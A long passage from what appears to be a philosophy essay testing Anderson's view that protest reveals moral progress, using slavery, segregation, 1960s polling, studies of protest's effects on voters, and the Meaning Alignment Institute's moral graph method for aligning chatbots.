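Anderson's account of the bias of power suggests discounting protest by the powerful. An advantage of this approach is that one can usually tell who holds power without deciding whether a norm is right. No slaveholder, for example, would have denied that masters could whip slaves but not the reverse.

The filter also needs evidence that power biases judgement, and that evidence would be circular if it consisted only of moral views that people now reject. But slaveholders also got facts wrong. Anderson cites Howell Cobb, one of the founders of the Confederacy, who opposed a plan in 1865 to enlist slaves as soldiers. He wrote that if slaves made good soldiers, the whole Southern theory of slavery was wrong. Black soldiers had by then been fighting for the Union for over two years, which even a person with no opinion about slavery could see was evidence against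 his theory.

School desegregation is a harder case, because white parents said they were the weaker party. They faced federal judges they could not vote out, and in 1957 President Eisenhower sent paratroopers to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce a court order. But they had governors, school boards and about a hundred members of Congress on their side, while most Black Southerners could not vote. Prince Edward County in Virginia closed its public schools for five years to avoid desegregating them. White families set up private schools, and many Black children went without schooling. So the facts about power support discounting the white protest, although one has to look at more than a single confrontation to see this.

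The filter does not settle the dispute over women's suffrage, because the women of the Anti-Suffrage League lacked the vote just as the suffragists did. Táíwò warns in Jacobin that deference empowers the elite members of a group. His warning applies to the League's leaders, who were mostly well off, but also to many leading suffragists. The filter also admits people who support a norm only because they lack power. When activists attacked segregation in North Carolina, white officials asked Black residents to testify that they were satisfied with it, knowing that the residents would lose their jobs if they said otherwise. Anderson reports that white people then found this testimony more credible because the witnesses were so "respectable".

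The Canadian philosopher Trudy Govier rejects adjusting standards of credibility to favour marginalised people. She calls it "unfair and dangerous", and fears that it could lead people to dismiss scientific and legal expertise. This is a good objection to believing whatever the weaker party says about vaccines, for example, but it applies less well to Anderson, who uses protest largely to find out which rules people accept. People's own refusal is strong evidence of that, and no expert knows better than they do what they accept.

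Even a well-founded suspicion of bias doesn't show that powerful protesters are wrong. In *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, the philosopher Benedict Lane points out that it is a fallacy to reject a belief merely because it came from a bad process. The people who hold it might have reached it without that process. Protesters' power is therefore a reason to give their protest less weight and to check their claims against other evidence, but not a reason to ignore them.

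### Counting only those who bear the costs

Another proposal is to count only protest by people whom a norm burdens. They know what the norm does to them and have the least reason to pretend that it works well.

Every change of norms makes somebody worse off. Immediate emancipation threatened to bankrupt planters whose wealth was mostly in slaves, and the mothers who marched in New York did not want small children to travel to distant schools. In the invented town where tenants could draw water only after the householders, repeal meant that householders had to wait. Dismissing such losses as the loss of an unfair advantage assumes that the advantage was unfair, which the protest was supposed to help establish.

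Comparing the size of the burdens avoids this assumption. Under the old rule, tenants got muddy water, and under the new one, householders wait a few more minutes for clean water. Anyone can see that the first burden is heavier without deciding who should go first. The comparison does assume that a tenant's thirst matters as much as a householder's, and it helps less when a change harms a few people badly and benefits many slightly.

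It also helps to look at who has carried the burdens over time. Haslanger (2020), in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, discusses the political theorist Danielle Allen's point that some citizens lose out in every democracy, even when its decisions are just. In an unjust society, the same group sacrifices repeatedly while another benefits. White Southerners lost on school segregation after generations of winning on nearly everything that concerned race. A historian can document such a pattern whatever she thinks of segregation.

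Anderson can treat the pattern as a fault only if she assumes that people who live under common rules should share the burdens. This is a moral premise, but it does not beg the question against slaveholders because, as she reports, slavery's defenders generally accepted that justice required reciprocity. They claimed that slavery met this requirement because masters looked after their slaves, but the accounts of people who had escaped contradicted this.

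### Counting only claims that everyone could accept

A contractualist such as Anderson would naturally filter protesters' claims by asking whether everyone could accept them. No claim seems to pass this test, since slaves and slaveholders would reject each other's claims about slavery. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who developed the best-known theory of this kind, asks instead which principles nobody could reasonably reject. But people who disagree about slavery will also disagree about whose rejection is reasonable, so calling a rejection reasonable can presuppose a view about slavery.

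In a 2020 paper, Anderson argues that an institution is unjust if it relies on force or false claims and would lose its support without them. Slavery relied on both. Slave states made it a crime to teach Black people to read, Southern post offices censored antislavery tracts, and Congress for a time refused to consider antislavery petitions. Southerners wrote a great deal about how to manage slaves, but the historian James Oakes, whom Anderson quotes, found that none of these writers could name a slave whom arguments for slavery had genuinely convinced.

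Force is a poor test by itself. The Union army used force to help end slavery, paratroopers escorted Black pupils into a school in Little Rock, and nearly every law compels somebody. Falsehood is a better test, because people can check a factual claim without first deciding who is in the right. Haslanger applies this test to protest, arguing that nobody need honour a demand that rests on refutable claims. She observes that neo-Nazis and opponents of vaccination can also feel they have seen through the accepted view of society. Slaveholders, for example, predicted that freed people would starve or start a race war. Anti-suffragists predicted that the vote would divide families, although women had been voting in New Zealand since 1893.

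People with false beliefs can also have a sound complaint. Many of the Jamaicans who rebelled in 1831 had heard, falsely, that the king had freed them. A strict filter would exclude their revolt for that reason. A better one would keep any complaint that would survive the correction of the mistake. Enslaved Jamaicans would still have objected to slavery if they had known the truth. A slaveholder who gave up his false beliefs about Black people might still have wanted their labour, but he would have had little left to justify demanding it. Haslanger similarly distinguishes a complaint from simple displeasure. A child who whines about bedtime shows that she dislikes the rule, but she gives her parents no reason to change it.

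Treating protest as evidence still requires the moral premise that the slaves' suffering and freedom matter at least somewhat. A slaveholder could say, without getting any fact wrong, that he cares about his property and does not care what his slaves want. No further fact about the plantation will prove the premise to someone who denies it, and Haslanger concedes that some disputes may come down to a fundamental moral disagreement. But the premise is much weaker than the conclusion that slavery is wrong. Many of slavery's defenders accepted it, and went to great lengths to argue that slaves were happy.

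### What a procedure can exclude

One might hope to sort protests without any moral premise by finding the right procedure and accepting its results. Lane examines this idea through Kitcher's ideal conversation among informed and sympathetic equals. Anyone who wants relief from a situation can ask for it there, and the request becomes urgent if the other participants would support it.

Lane argues that if the procedure alone defines progress, nobody may exclude a participant because of what he believes or how he came to believe it, or rule out a result beforehand because it seems repugnant. A slaveholder could therefore take part and complain about the loss of his slaves.

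The slaveholder's complaint would presumably fail, because former slaves taking part as equals would not second it. But then the requirement of equality rules out the complaint, and slaveholders would have rejected that requirement for the same reasons they rejected abolition. Kitcher tries to justify the rules of the conversation from history. He takes abolition, feminism and gay rights as clear cases of progress and looks for the form of inquiry they approximate. Lane quotes him recommending that students of this history "focus only on the heroes", but someone who regarded the segregationists as heroes would derive different rules.

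Lane calls the prospects of pure proceduralism an open question, but he argues that Kitcher's version faces a dilemma. Kitcher must either appeal to some standard of right and wrong outside the procedure, in which case the procedure no longer defines progress, or accept that people do nothing wrong by leaving a norm as it is when nobody complains.

Anderson can take the first course, because her argument requires only that contention make a better outcome more likely. She can then treat filters as checks on an instrument. Thermometer makers used to mark their thermometers at the known temperatures of melting ice and boiling water so that people could measure unknown ones. Haslanger similarly treats the wrongness of the slave trade as something people know before they have a theory of justice. One can study what distinguished the protests that were right about slavery from those that were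 wrong, then look for the same features in a protest about a norm still in dispute.

This is a sensible way to learn about new norms, but it gives up part of what Anderson wanted. If the filters rely on the assumption that abolition was progress, she cannot also use them to prove that to somebody who doubts it. She has to use facts the doubter can check and premises he shares, such as reciprocity.

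### How far a protest should change a belief

Filters need not simply admit some protests and reject others. An illustrative calculation, with invented figures, shows how they can work by degrees. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain norm is wrong. In an open society, the people who bear its costs will protest with probability 0.4 if it is wrong and 0.1 if it is not. By Bayes's rule, her belief after a protest should be

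P(wrong | protest) = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.5.

Under repression, people protest much less often, say with probability 0.05 if the norm is wrong and 0.005 if it is not.

| Society | Chance of protest if the norm is wrong | Chance of protest if it is not | Belief after protest | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.4 | 0.1 | 50% | about 14% |
| Repressive | 0.05 | 0.005 | about 71% | about 19% |

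In this example, protest under repression is stronger evidence than protest in the open society because fear is assumed to deter people with small grievances more than people with serious ones. If repression instead cut both of the open society's probabilities by a factor of ten, to 0.04 and 0.01, a protest would raise her belief to 50 per cent, the same as in the open society.

Now suppose that in the open society, after the first protest, the people who benefit from the norm protest against its repeal. They would probably do so whatever the norm's merits, say with probability 0.5 if the norm is wrong and 0.6 if it is not. If the two protests are otherwise independent, the second lowers the observer's belief that the norm is wrong from 50 per cent to about 45 per cent. It counts as evidence, but only weakly, because it was almost as likely in either case.

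Protest is weak evidence against a norm if people would protest whether or not the norm was fair. Prisoners, for example, complain about prison whether or not their sentences are fair, so their complaints alone should not change anyone's mind much. Applying this rule to everyone, including the people a norm burdens, answers the symmetry objection better than excluding one side's protest does.

The answer still depends on where the probabilities come from. To estimate how often people protest against norms that are not wrong, the observer must already have judged a fair number of norms, and a segregationist who judged them differently would get different estimates. The two could at least compare their estimates and check who better predicted matters of fact, such as what would happen in a town that desegregated its schools.

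### Those who cannot protest

Many political theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. This all-affected principle gives the symmetry objection some of its appeal, since abolition affected slaveholders. But the principle does not entitle them to the outcome they wanted. It is also hard to settle who is affected, because that depends on what people might decide. A decision about American slavery could affect mill workers in Manchester and people born a century later. Kitcher wants everyone potentially affected to take part in his conversation, and Lane remarks that where to draw the boundary is "a tricky question" for Kitcher.

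However one defines the affected group, some of its members, such as infants, animals, people not yet born and some people with severe cognitive disabilities, can't organise or make claims. If protest by those affected were necessary for knowing that a change is progress, nobody could know that any change made for the sake of these members was progress.

The history of surgery on babies makes this very hard to believe. Until the 1980s surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors thought babies did not feel pain as adults do, and partly because they feared the drugs. In 1985 an American mother, Jill Lawson, learned that her premature son had undergone heart surgery with a drug that paralysed him but did not relieve pain, and began a public campaign. In 1987 the physician Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported a trial on premature babies having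 a similar operation. Those who also received a strong painkiller had smaller stress responses and fewer complications afterwards. Doctors changed their practice, and they had excellent reason to think the new one was better.

The probability example shows why silence is no objection here. If a being cannot protest, the chance of protest is zero whether or not the norm is wrong, so silence leaves the observer's belief unchanged at 20 per cent, and she needs evidence other than protest.

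Defenders of a strict requirement could say that proxies protest on behalf of those who can't. Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that assesses animal charities, compares the animal movement with British abolitionism because both try to persuade people with little or no personal connection to the victims. Anderson's view allows for this, because she distinguishes the respect due to those who can make demands from the moral consideration due to any being on whose behalf someone can properly make a claim.

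But if proxies count, the symmetry objection returns, because people with opposite aims can claim to speak for the same beings. Henry Hughes, a Mississippi lawyer who defended slavery, described masters as the legislative representatives of their slaves and slaves as their constituents. Enslaved people could at least show by running away that their masters did not represent them, but a calf cannot contradict either the farmer or the campaigner who claims to speak for it. Tilton argues that outsiders can achieve a marginalised group's standpoint, but they do so largely by listening to its members, which is impossible if none of them can say anything.

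A proxy's claim is therefore only as credible as the evidence for it. Lawson's claim became much stronger when doctors could measure the babies' stress hormones. Some infants can also judge as adults whether their proxies were right. In 1993 people born with atypical sex characteristics founded the Intersex Society of North America to protest against the surgery that doctors had performed on many of them as children, usually with their parents' consent. Societies have also been too quick to assume that a group cannot speak for itself. Many people with intellectual disabilities have run their own advocacy organisations since the 1970s, so a proxy should have asked them.

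Another reply is that animals do resist. Cattle break out of slaughterhouses, and elephants attack their trainers. Researchers have measured what hens want by making them push through weighted doors, and found that a hen about to lay will push hard to reach a nest. Her effort is good evidence that a cage without a nest burdens her. It is the same general kind of evidence as escape from slavery, because it shows how much the animal will give up to get away from one condition or reach another.

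A cow's resistance is much weaker evidence about what is best for her overall. She may fight a vet as hard as she fights a slaughterman, and a baby screams at a vaccination that could save its life. People who fled slavery knew what they were leaving and usually had some idea of where they were going, but the cow does not know what the vet is for or what happens without one. People who will be born in 2150 cannot resist anything now. They may protest eventually, but the people who made the decisions will be dead by then.

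The most plausible reply is to weaken the condition and treat contention as an important source of evidence about norms that burden people who can protest. Other sources can provide evidence about norms that burden those who cannot. This fits Sauer's view that social movements are only one of several drivers of moral progress. Weakening the condition means giving up the claim that nobody can call a change progress until the affected have contended for it.

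Even the weaker condition is hard for a society to meet. If people can speak but have not, someone has to find out whether they are content, frightened or unaware that anyone would listen. When those affected cannot speak, the evidence should not come only from those who profit from the norm. For example, an egg producer may know more about hens than anyone else in the country, but someone with no financial interest in egg production should also test which cage the hens choose.

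## What polls and studies of protest show

Polling is one way to find out whether people who stay quiet are content. American pollsters asked about segregation and the protests against it throughout the civil rights movement, so their records show what people told surveys about a norm while it was still being fought over. Social scientists have since used such records, along with election results and experiments, to study whether protest changes the minds of people who only watch.

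### What Americans told pollsters in the 1960s

In May 1961 Black and white volunteers known as the Freedom Riders took buses into the South to test court rulings against segregated bus stations. Mobs beat them and burned one of the buses. The Roper Center's *iPOLL Search Results*, a printout from an archive of old polls, records a survey of 1,502 adults at the end of that month. Among the two-thirds who could say something about who the Riders were, 61 per cent disapproved of what they were doing and 22 per cent approved. Fifty-seven per cent thought sit-ins at lunch counters, "freedom buses" and other demonstrations would hurt Black people's chances of integration in the South, and 28 per cent thought they would help.

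The March on Washington of August 1963, where Martin Luther King gave his most famous speech, was also unpopular beforehand. Of the 71 per cent of Americans who had heard about the plan, 23 per cent viewed it favourably and 60 per cent unfavourably, including 18 per cent who said it would accomplish nothing and 7 per cent who predicted violence. (The Los Angeles Times' *March on Washington* (2013) gives slightly different figures, 63 per cent unfavourable and 22 per cent favourable.) The march was peaceful, but opinion of demonstrations got worse. In June 1963, Gallup found that 60 per cent of Americans thought mass demonstrations hurt the cause of racial equality. In May 1964, 74 per cent thought so and 16 per cent thought they helped.

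President Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act five weeks after that second poll ended. The demonstrations seem unlikely to have set the cause back, so the majority was probably wrong about tactics. But most of these questions were about the likely effects of protest, and someone could believe segregation was unjust while thinking sit-ins were unwise.

The public was closer to the movement on the norm itself. Kohut (2015), in *Despite mixed views on civil rights in 1965, Americans largely supported Selma*, reports that Americans approved of the new Civil Rights Act by 58 per cent to 31 in October 1964, and that 76 per cent favoured a voting rights law in April 1965. But they wanted change to come more slowly than the protesters did. In another poll, 68 per cent wanted the Act enforced with moderation and 19 per cent wanted it enforced vigorously. In October 1964, 73 per cent said that Black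 people should stop demonstrating now that they had made their point, even though some of their demands had not been met.

An official who took advice from a representative sample in 1964 would therefore have kept the new law, enforced it gently and asked the protesters to go home. She would have learned that most Americans accepted equal rights in principle, but very little about whether life under segregation was bearable, since most of the people she asked were not subjected to it.

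### What Black Americans told them

In April 1963 the National Opinion Research Center asked whether King was moving too fast. Among Black respondents, 8 per cent said yes, 71 per cent said his speed was right and 21 per cent wanted him to go faster. In the same group, 72 per cent said they would join a peaceful march for equal rights in their own area. These figures come from about 170 people, 11 per cent of the sample, so each could easily be off by seven percentage points, but the gap between Black and white opinion was far larger than that.

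Bobo (1988), in *Attitudes Toward the Black Political Movement*, compared the two groups' answers to the same questions in national surveys from 1964 onwards:

| Percentage who said that | White, 1964 | Black, 1964 | White, 1968 | Black, 1968 | White, 1974 | Black, 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| civil rights leaders were pushing too fast | 74 | 9 | 71 | 8 | 45 | 7 |
| most of Black people's actions had been violent | 70 | 17 | 79 | 31 | 35 | 18 |
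| their actions had hurt their cause | 72 | 11 | 74 | 16 | 43 | 15 |

A national total almost entirely hides this difference. If 11 per cent of a sample is Black, and B and W are the percentages of Black and white respondents who give some answer, then (leaving out everybody else)

total = 0.11 × B + 0.89 × W.

The total is about 67 per cent with the 1964 figures for "too fast", and would have been 66 per cent if no Black respondent had given that answer.

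The breakdown also shows that seven in ten white respondents wrongly thought most civil rights protests had been violent. Riots had broken out in Harlem, Rochester and other northern cities in the summer of 1964, but the great majority of protests had been peaceful. The error fits Anderson's account of the bias of power, since it made the protesters easier to dismiss. Few people had any direct experience of the protests that might have corrected it.

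Bobo attributes white disapproval of the movement partly to prejudice and partly to white people defending their group's position. White opinion of the movement improved only after 1968, when there was less protest to feel threatened by. Yet between 1964 and 1968, white support for the principle of integrated schools rose from 64 to 73 per cent, and white support for Black people's freedom to live where they liked rose from 65 to 73 per cent. Many white Americans apparently came to support the movement's aims without coming to like the movement. Protest may have helped to persuade them, or white opinion may have been changing anyway as more white people went to college and older people died, but the polls can't distinguish between these explanations.

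A poll question from August 1966 comes close to what Anderson calls table-turning. Pollsters asked white people whether they would think it justified to march and demonstrate if they were in the same position as Black people. Fifty-four per cent said no.

Black respondents disagreed among themselves, too. In January 1965, 64 per cent of them said that keeping children out of school to protest against segregation was a bad idea, and 19 per cent said it was a good one. The New York school boycott had used this method a year earlier. A very large protest by affected people can therefore use a method that most affected people reject.

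Support for protest did not rise with hardship either. In *Protest*, the sociologist Gary Marx (1966) used interviews from a nationwide survey to class Black Americans as militant, moderate or conservative on civil rights. About 3% of those with no schooling counted as militant, compared with 70% of those with some postgraduate training. Among the most religious, the figure was about 10%, and among the least religious it was more than 70%. One domestic worker told the interviewer that most Black people were too lazy to deserve equal rights. Marx thought that education raised people's morale and led them to compare their lives with those of white people in similar positions. A pollster who used militancy to measure harm would have concluded that segregation did the most harm to Black people with postgraduate training.

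For much of this period, officials could not easily have got a breakdown by race. *Racial Attitudes in Fifteen American Cities* (Campbell and Schuman, 1968) describes surveys that the pollster Louis Harris carried out in 1963 and 1965 as the first large national studies of Black attitudes. According to the record of another survey, *Negro Political Attitudes, 1964* (Marx, 2007), researchers studying anti-Semitism decided to interview many more Black people partly because of the riots in the summer of 1964.

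A breakdown by race would have shown the official that people living under segregation believed, by about eight to one, that their protests were helping. She would still have had to decide how to interpret that belief. *Southern Racial Attitudes* (Matthews and Prothro, 1962) found extreme differences between Black and white Southerners, but such differences do not show which group is right. The symmetry objection therefore applies to survey answers as much as to marches.

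Black and white Americans sometimes agreed about a protest. In March 1965 state troopers in Selma, Alabama, attacked people marching for the right to vote. Kohut reports that in a poll that May, 95 per cent of Black respondents sided with the demonstrators. Among white respondents, 46 per cent sided with the demonstrators and 21 per cent with the state of Alabama. So a general sample could recognise an injustice that had been shown on the evening news. King's own standing did not benefit for long. According to the Pew Research Center, 41 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of him in May 1963, and a third did in August 1966.

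### Interracial marriage, 1958 to 2021

In June 1958 Richard Loving, a white man, married Mildred Jeter, a Black woman, in Washington, D.C. A few weeks later, police in Virginia arrested them at their home for marrying. In a poll that year, 4 per cent of Americans said they approved of such marriages. By 2021 the figure was 94 per cent, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021).

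The wording of the question strongly affected the results. In January 1965, Gallup asked Americans about laws that made marriage between Black and white people a crime, and found 48 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against. In 1968, a year after the Supreme Court struck down all such laws in Loving v. Virginia, Gallup asked whether people approved of marriage between "whites and nonwhites", and 72 per cent of Americans disapproved. Many people evidently disliked these marriages but didn't want them to be a crime. The results also depended on the population polled. Only 21 per cent of Swedes disapproved in 1968, so representative samples of Americans and Swedes would have given opposite verdicts on the same norm.

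In 1968, 17 per cent of white adults and 56 per cent of non-white adults approved of marriage between Black and white people. White approval did not reach a majority until 1997. According to Gallup's *In U.S., 87% Approve of Black-White Marriage, vs. 4% in 1958* (2013), 1968 was the first year in which the company could report reliable figures by race, so this series does not show what Black Americans thought when police arrested the Lovings in 1958.

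Black opinion was less united on interracial marriage than on King. Nearly three in ten Black Southerners in the 1965 poll favoured making it a crime, compared with one in seven Black people elsewhere. Some of those Southerners may have meant it, while others may have seen no advantage in telling a stranger at the door that they opposed their state's laws.

The norm against interracial marriage most harmed people who had married someone of another race or wanted to, so race alone is a crude guide to who was harmed. Even in 2010, Black-white couples were less than 1 per cent of married couples in the United States, so a sample of 1,500 married Americans would have contained fewer than 15 people in such a marriage. A national poll in 1958 could easily have missed them altogether.

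The deaths of disapproving generations can't fully explain the change in opinion. In 2021, 91 per cent of Americans aged 50 and over approved. These people had been at least 20 in 1991, when approval was 64 per cent among people under 30, 56 per cent among those aged 30 to 49 and 27 per cent among those over 50. Unless disapproving people died or left the country at an extraordinary rate, a large share of them had changed their minds as adults.

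No mass movement marched for interracial marriage in those thirty years. The Lovings had defied the law and then fought it in court. After the ruling, people could see what happened when interracial couples married openly, which makes the later period something like an experiment in living. But the polls measure only agreement, which doesn't establish that the change was an improvement. A majority of 94 per cent finds it an obvious improvement, but 94 per cent of the 1958 sample would have been just as confident that it was a decline.

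### Protest and white voters

To learn whether protest itself changes onlookers' views, a researcher has to know what they would have thought without it. The political scientist Omar Wasow attempted this for Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. He recorded whether each American county had a protest within 100 miles in the two years before a presidential election, then compared how the Democratic vote changed in counties with and without a nearby protest. He treated the Democratic vote share as a rough measure of support for Black people's interests because the Democrats had become the party of civil rights by then. Since election returns do not show who cast which vote, he also examined counties where at least 90 percent of residents were white.

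In those counties, nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 percentage points. Protests in which protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points, depending on the method of analysis.

Places with riots may differ from other places in ways that also affect elections, so Wasow used rain to isolate the effect of the violence. After King's assassination on 4 April 1968, violent protest broke out in more than a hundred places, but less often where it was raining. Rain in the second week of April has no obvious effect of its own on how people vote in November. Comparing wetter with drier counties, Wasow estimated that the violence lowered the vote share of the Democratic candidate, Hubert Humphrey, by 5.6 to 7.9 points in largely white counties. Rain on days with few protests made no detectable difference. When he simulated the election without the violence,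 using a smaller estimate of about two points, Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in three-quarters of the trials.

Wasow thinks newspapers and television explain the difference. In an article for the political science website Good Authority, he writes that the national press had mostly ignored Black people's concerns and much of the Southern press defended segregation. Peaceful protest, especially when the police attacked it, led to front pages about rights, but when protesters were violent the coverage was about riots. In polls Wasow collected, the share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 per cent in December 1962 to 48 per cent in mid-1963, after the police in Birmingham, Alabama, had turned dogs and fire hoses on children.

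The rise and fall in attention is the most convincing part of this evidence. The estimates for votes are less certain. Rain falls on whole regions at once, so a week's weather across thousands of counties provides far fewer independent comparisons than the number of counties suggests. The rainfall estimate is also three or four times the 1.6 to 1.8 points that Wasow found by directly comparing similar counties for the same month. And some people might have voted for Nixon because they feared disorder, without changing their opinion of segregation.

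Violence does not always have this effect. The political scientist Ryan Enos and two colleagues found that local voters became more willing to support spending on public schools after the Los Angeles riot of 1992. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Enos warns against applying Wasow's results to the present, because the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones and happened when racial tension was close to its peak for the century.

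Effects of protest that last for decades are even harder to establish. Soumyajit Mazumder, also a political scientist, used surveys from 2006 to 2011 and found that white people in counties with civil rights protests in the early 1960s were more likely to be Democrats, more likely to support affirmative action and less resentful of Black people. Biggs, Barrie and Andrews (2020), in *Did Local Civil Rights Protest Liberalize Whites’ Racial Attitudes?*, object that this analysis leaves out college education. Students led many of the sit-ins, and white people in college towns tend to be liberal. A county with a large university could therefore have had both protests in 1960 and tolerant white residents in 2010, even if the protests changed nobody's mind. Because of this serious omission, Mazumder's finding is at best weak evidence that protest has a lasting effect.

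### Tactics that put people off

Experiments avoid the problem of where protests happen, because the researcher decides who hears about which protest. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six in 2020. Participants read about or watched activists who either protested moderately or did something more extreme, such as blocking a highway or damaging property. In all six, people who learned of the extreme action supported the movement less, and in five they also became less favourable to its cause. The movements included campaigns for animal rights, against abortion and against Donald Trump, and the loss of support hardly depended on the participants' own politics. Participants found the extreme action immoral, felt less in common with the activists who took it, and supported the movement less.

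This matches what Americans told pollsters about sit-ins. It creates a problem for Anderson, because the interference that makes powerful people attend to a complaint may also reduce public sympathy for the protesters. Feinberg and colleagues call this conflict the activist's dilemma.

The experiments measure people's first reaction to a single incident, but people usually hear about several groups with the same cause. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway, which annoyed the public. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the protest. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else might explain the link. If the protest did increase support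 for Friends of the Earth, then an unpopular group can still help its cause.

### The summer of 2020

On 25 May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man, by kneeling on his neck, and millions of Americans joined the protests that followed. Wasow wrote in June that the protests had at first looked like 1968 but now looked more like 1964, because the crowds were mostly peaceful and hundreds of videos showed police attacking them.

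Tyler Reny and Benjamin Newman used a survey that questioned a fresh sample of Americans every week to compare people interviewed just before the George Floyd protests with people interviewed just after. Opinions of the police fell abruptly, and more people said that Black Americans faced discrimination. But the shift was concentrated among liberals and people whose other answers showed little prejudice. Conservatives and more prejudiced respondents changed slightly and briefly, or not at all. Because the protests began within days of Floyd's killing, the study can't separate their effect from that of the video of his death.

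In national polls, support for the Black Lives Matter movement fell from 67 per cent in June 2020 to 55 per cent in September and 51 per cent in 2023. Between June and September 2020, it fell from 60 to 45 per cent among white adults but stayed at almost nine in ten among Black adults.

Even so, the Floyd protests of 2020 were exceptional. The economists Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons examined 14 American protest movements between 2017 and 2022, on subjects such as guns, immigration, the climate and women's rights. They compared surveys from before and after each movement began, and places with more and less protest. The protests set off a great deal of activity online, but the 13 movements other than the Floyd protests had almost no measurable effect on political attitudes or votes. The study partly addresses the complaint that writers on moral progress pick movements that succeeded. When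 researchers include ordinary movements, most do not measurably change onlookers' views, at least within the months or few years that such a study can cover.

### Protest for any cause

The clearest evidence that protest can change opinion comes from the Tea Party, a movement that few writers on moral progress mention. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing American tax returns, supporters of the new movement held rallies in hundreds of towns against taxes, public spending and President Obama's policies. Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared places where it rained that day with places where rain was equally likely but did not fall. The dry places had larger rallies, and afterwards they had stronger local Tea Party groups, more residents who agreed with the movement and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections. Each additional protester brought in well over one additional vote. Members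 of Congress from the dry districts also voted more conservatively.

Rain is useful to researchers because it falls on protests for good and bad causes alike, but this also means that an effect measured with it doesn't show whether the cause was good. Admirers of the Tea Party and admirers of King can both accept Madestam's and Wasow's results and still disagree about which movement improved the country. Protest can also turn people against what its organisers want. Neil Ketchley and Thoraya El-Rayyes found that Egyptians who lived near long-running protests after the 2011 revolution viewed democracy less favourably.

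To test Anderson's claim about bias, a study would have to measure whether onlookers' beliefs become more accurate, rather than how many onlookers support the movement. Researchers could start with some existing data. They could compare the belief that most civil rights protest in 1964 was violent with newspaper records. They could also compare the belief that Black Americans face discrimination with field experiments in which employers called back applicants with typically white names more often than applicants with typically Black names and equivalent CVs. Judged against those experiments, the 2020 protests made some people's beliefs more accurate, but most of these people already had more accurate beliefs than others did.

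The same test could fairly be applied to the Tea Party. A researcher could ask people in towns where it rained on the day of the rallies, and in towns where it stayed dry, what share of the federal budget went to welfare or foreign aid, and see which group's answers were closer to the true figure.

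## What a panel drawn from the general population can record

Opinion polls usually ask people whether they accept a norm. In 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, tried out a survey about whether one value is an improvement on another. It asked 500 Americans whether people grow wiser when they move from living by one value to living by another. The answers were meant to guide a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paid for the trial.

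In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) call the method moral graph elicitation. They reject both voting on values and averaging them, because people's values improve as they learn from experience. They write that an average would pick out "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". If their method finds the forward edge, a panel drawn from the general population could record moral progress.

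### From an interview to a moral graph

Each participant picks one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot. A Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters carried at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The participant says what ChatGPT should consider in its answer, and a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 then interviews the participant about that response.

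The interview is meant to uncover values in a narrow sense taken from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A value in this sense is a criterion that people use in choosing and that is not merely a means to something else. Someone looking for a restaurant to meet an old friend in wants it to be open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only intimacy is a value here, because she cherishes it for its own sake. People seldom describe their values this way unprompted, so the chatbot asks what they paid attention to when they made similar choices, or what someone they admire paid attention to. It then writes a values card with a title and a short list of things to attend to. The participant can ask for changes until she is satisfied. In the trial, 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card.

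If the new card closely resembles an earlier one, the program shows the participant the earlier card instead, and the participant says whether it fits. This keeps the number of cards manageable, but people who arrive late may have to settle for someone else's wording.

GPT-4 next pairs up related cards and writes a story about a person who moves from one value to the other. In one story from the trial, a person who wanted to instil discipline realises that the point of discipline was to give a sense of achievement, and that curiosity does this better. Each participant reads three stories about different pairs and answers yes, no or not sure to whether the person in each became wiser.

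By Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in some context if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs to choose by B there. A may clarify what was important about B all along, or balance B with other things that matter. Someone who moves from curiosity to a healthy family life has only turned to a different concern, and participants agreed that neither value was better.

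This definition does without a supreme moral principle, as Dewey did, but it still has the circularity problem, because the person who no longer needs B is judging by A. A convert to a cult may also feel that she no longer needs her old values and that the cult has shown her what was important about them. The vote is a partial safeguard, because the people who judge the story need not have made the move themselves.

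If most voters think the person in the story became wiser, the program draws an arrow from the old value to the new one. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial, the program drops an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way or if the answers are too scattered.

The last step ranks the values with PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders helped to devise for web pages. A value scores well if arrows lead to it from other values that score well. For N values, the score of value v in the usual version is

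R(v) = (1 − d)/N + d Σ R(u)/L(u),

where the sum runs over every value u that has an arrow to v, L(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, and d is normally 0.85. Suppose there are four values, with arrows from A to C, from B to C and from C to D. C has two incoming arrows and D has only one, so C would win a simple count. PageRank gives D about 41 per cent of the total score and C about 34 per cent, because the support for C also counts towards the value that people judged wiser than C.

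The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a post from before the trial, defends this with an example. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks Carla's is wiser than hers. Since Alice has accepted that Betty is wise about the matter, it seems reasonable to count Alice as supporting Carla's value too. But people can admire how someone lives without trusting her opinion of other people's values, and Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption needs more research.

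### What 500 Americans produced

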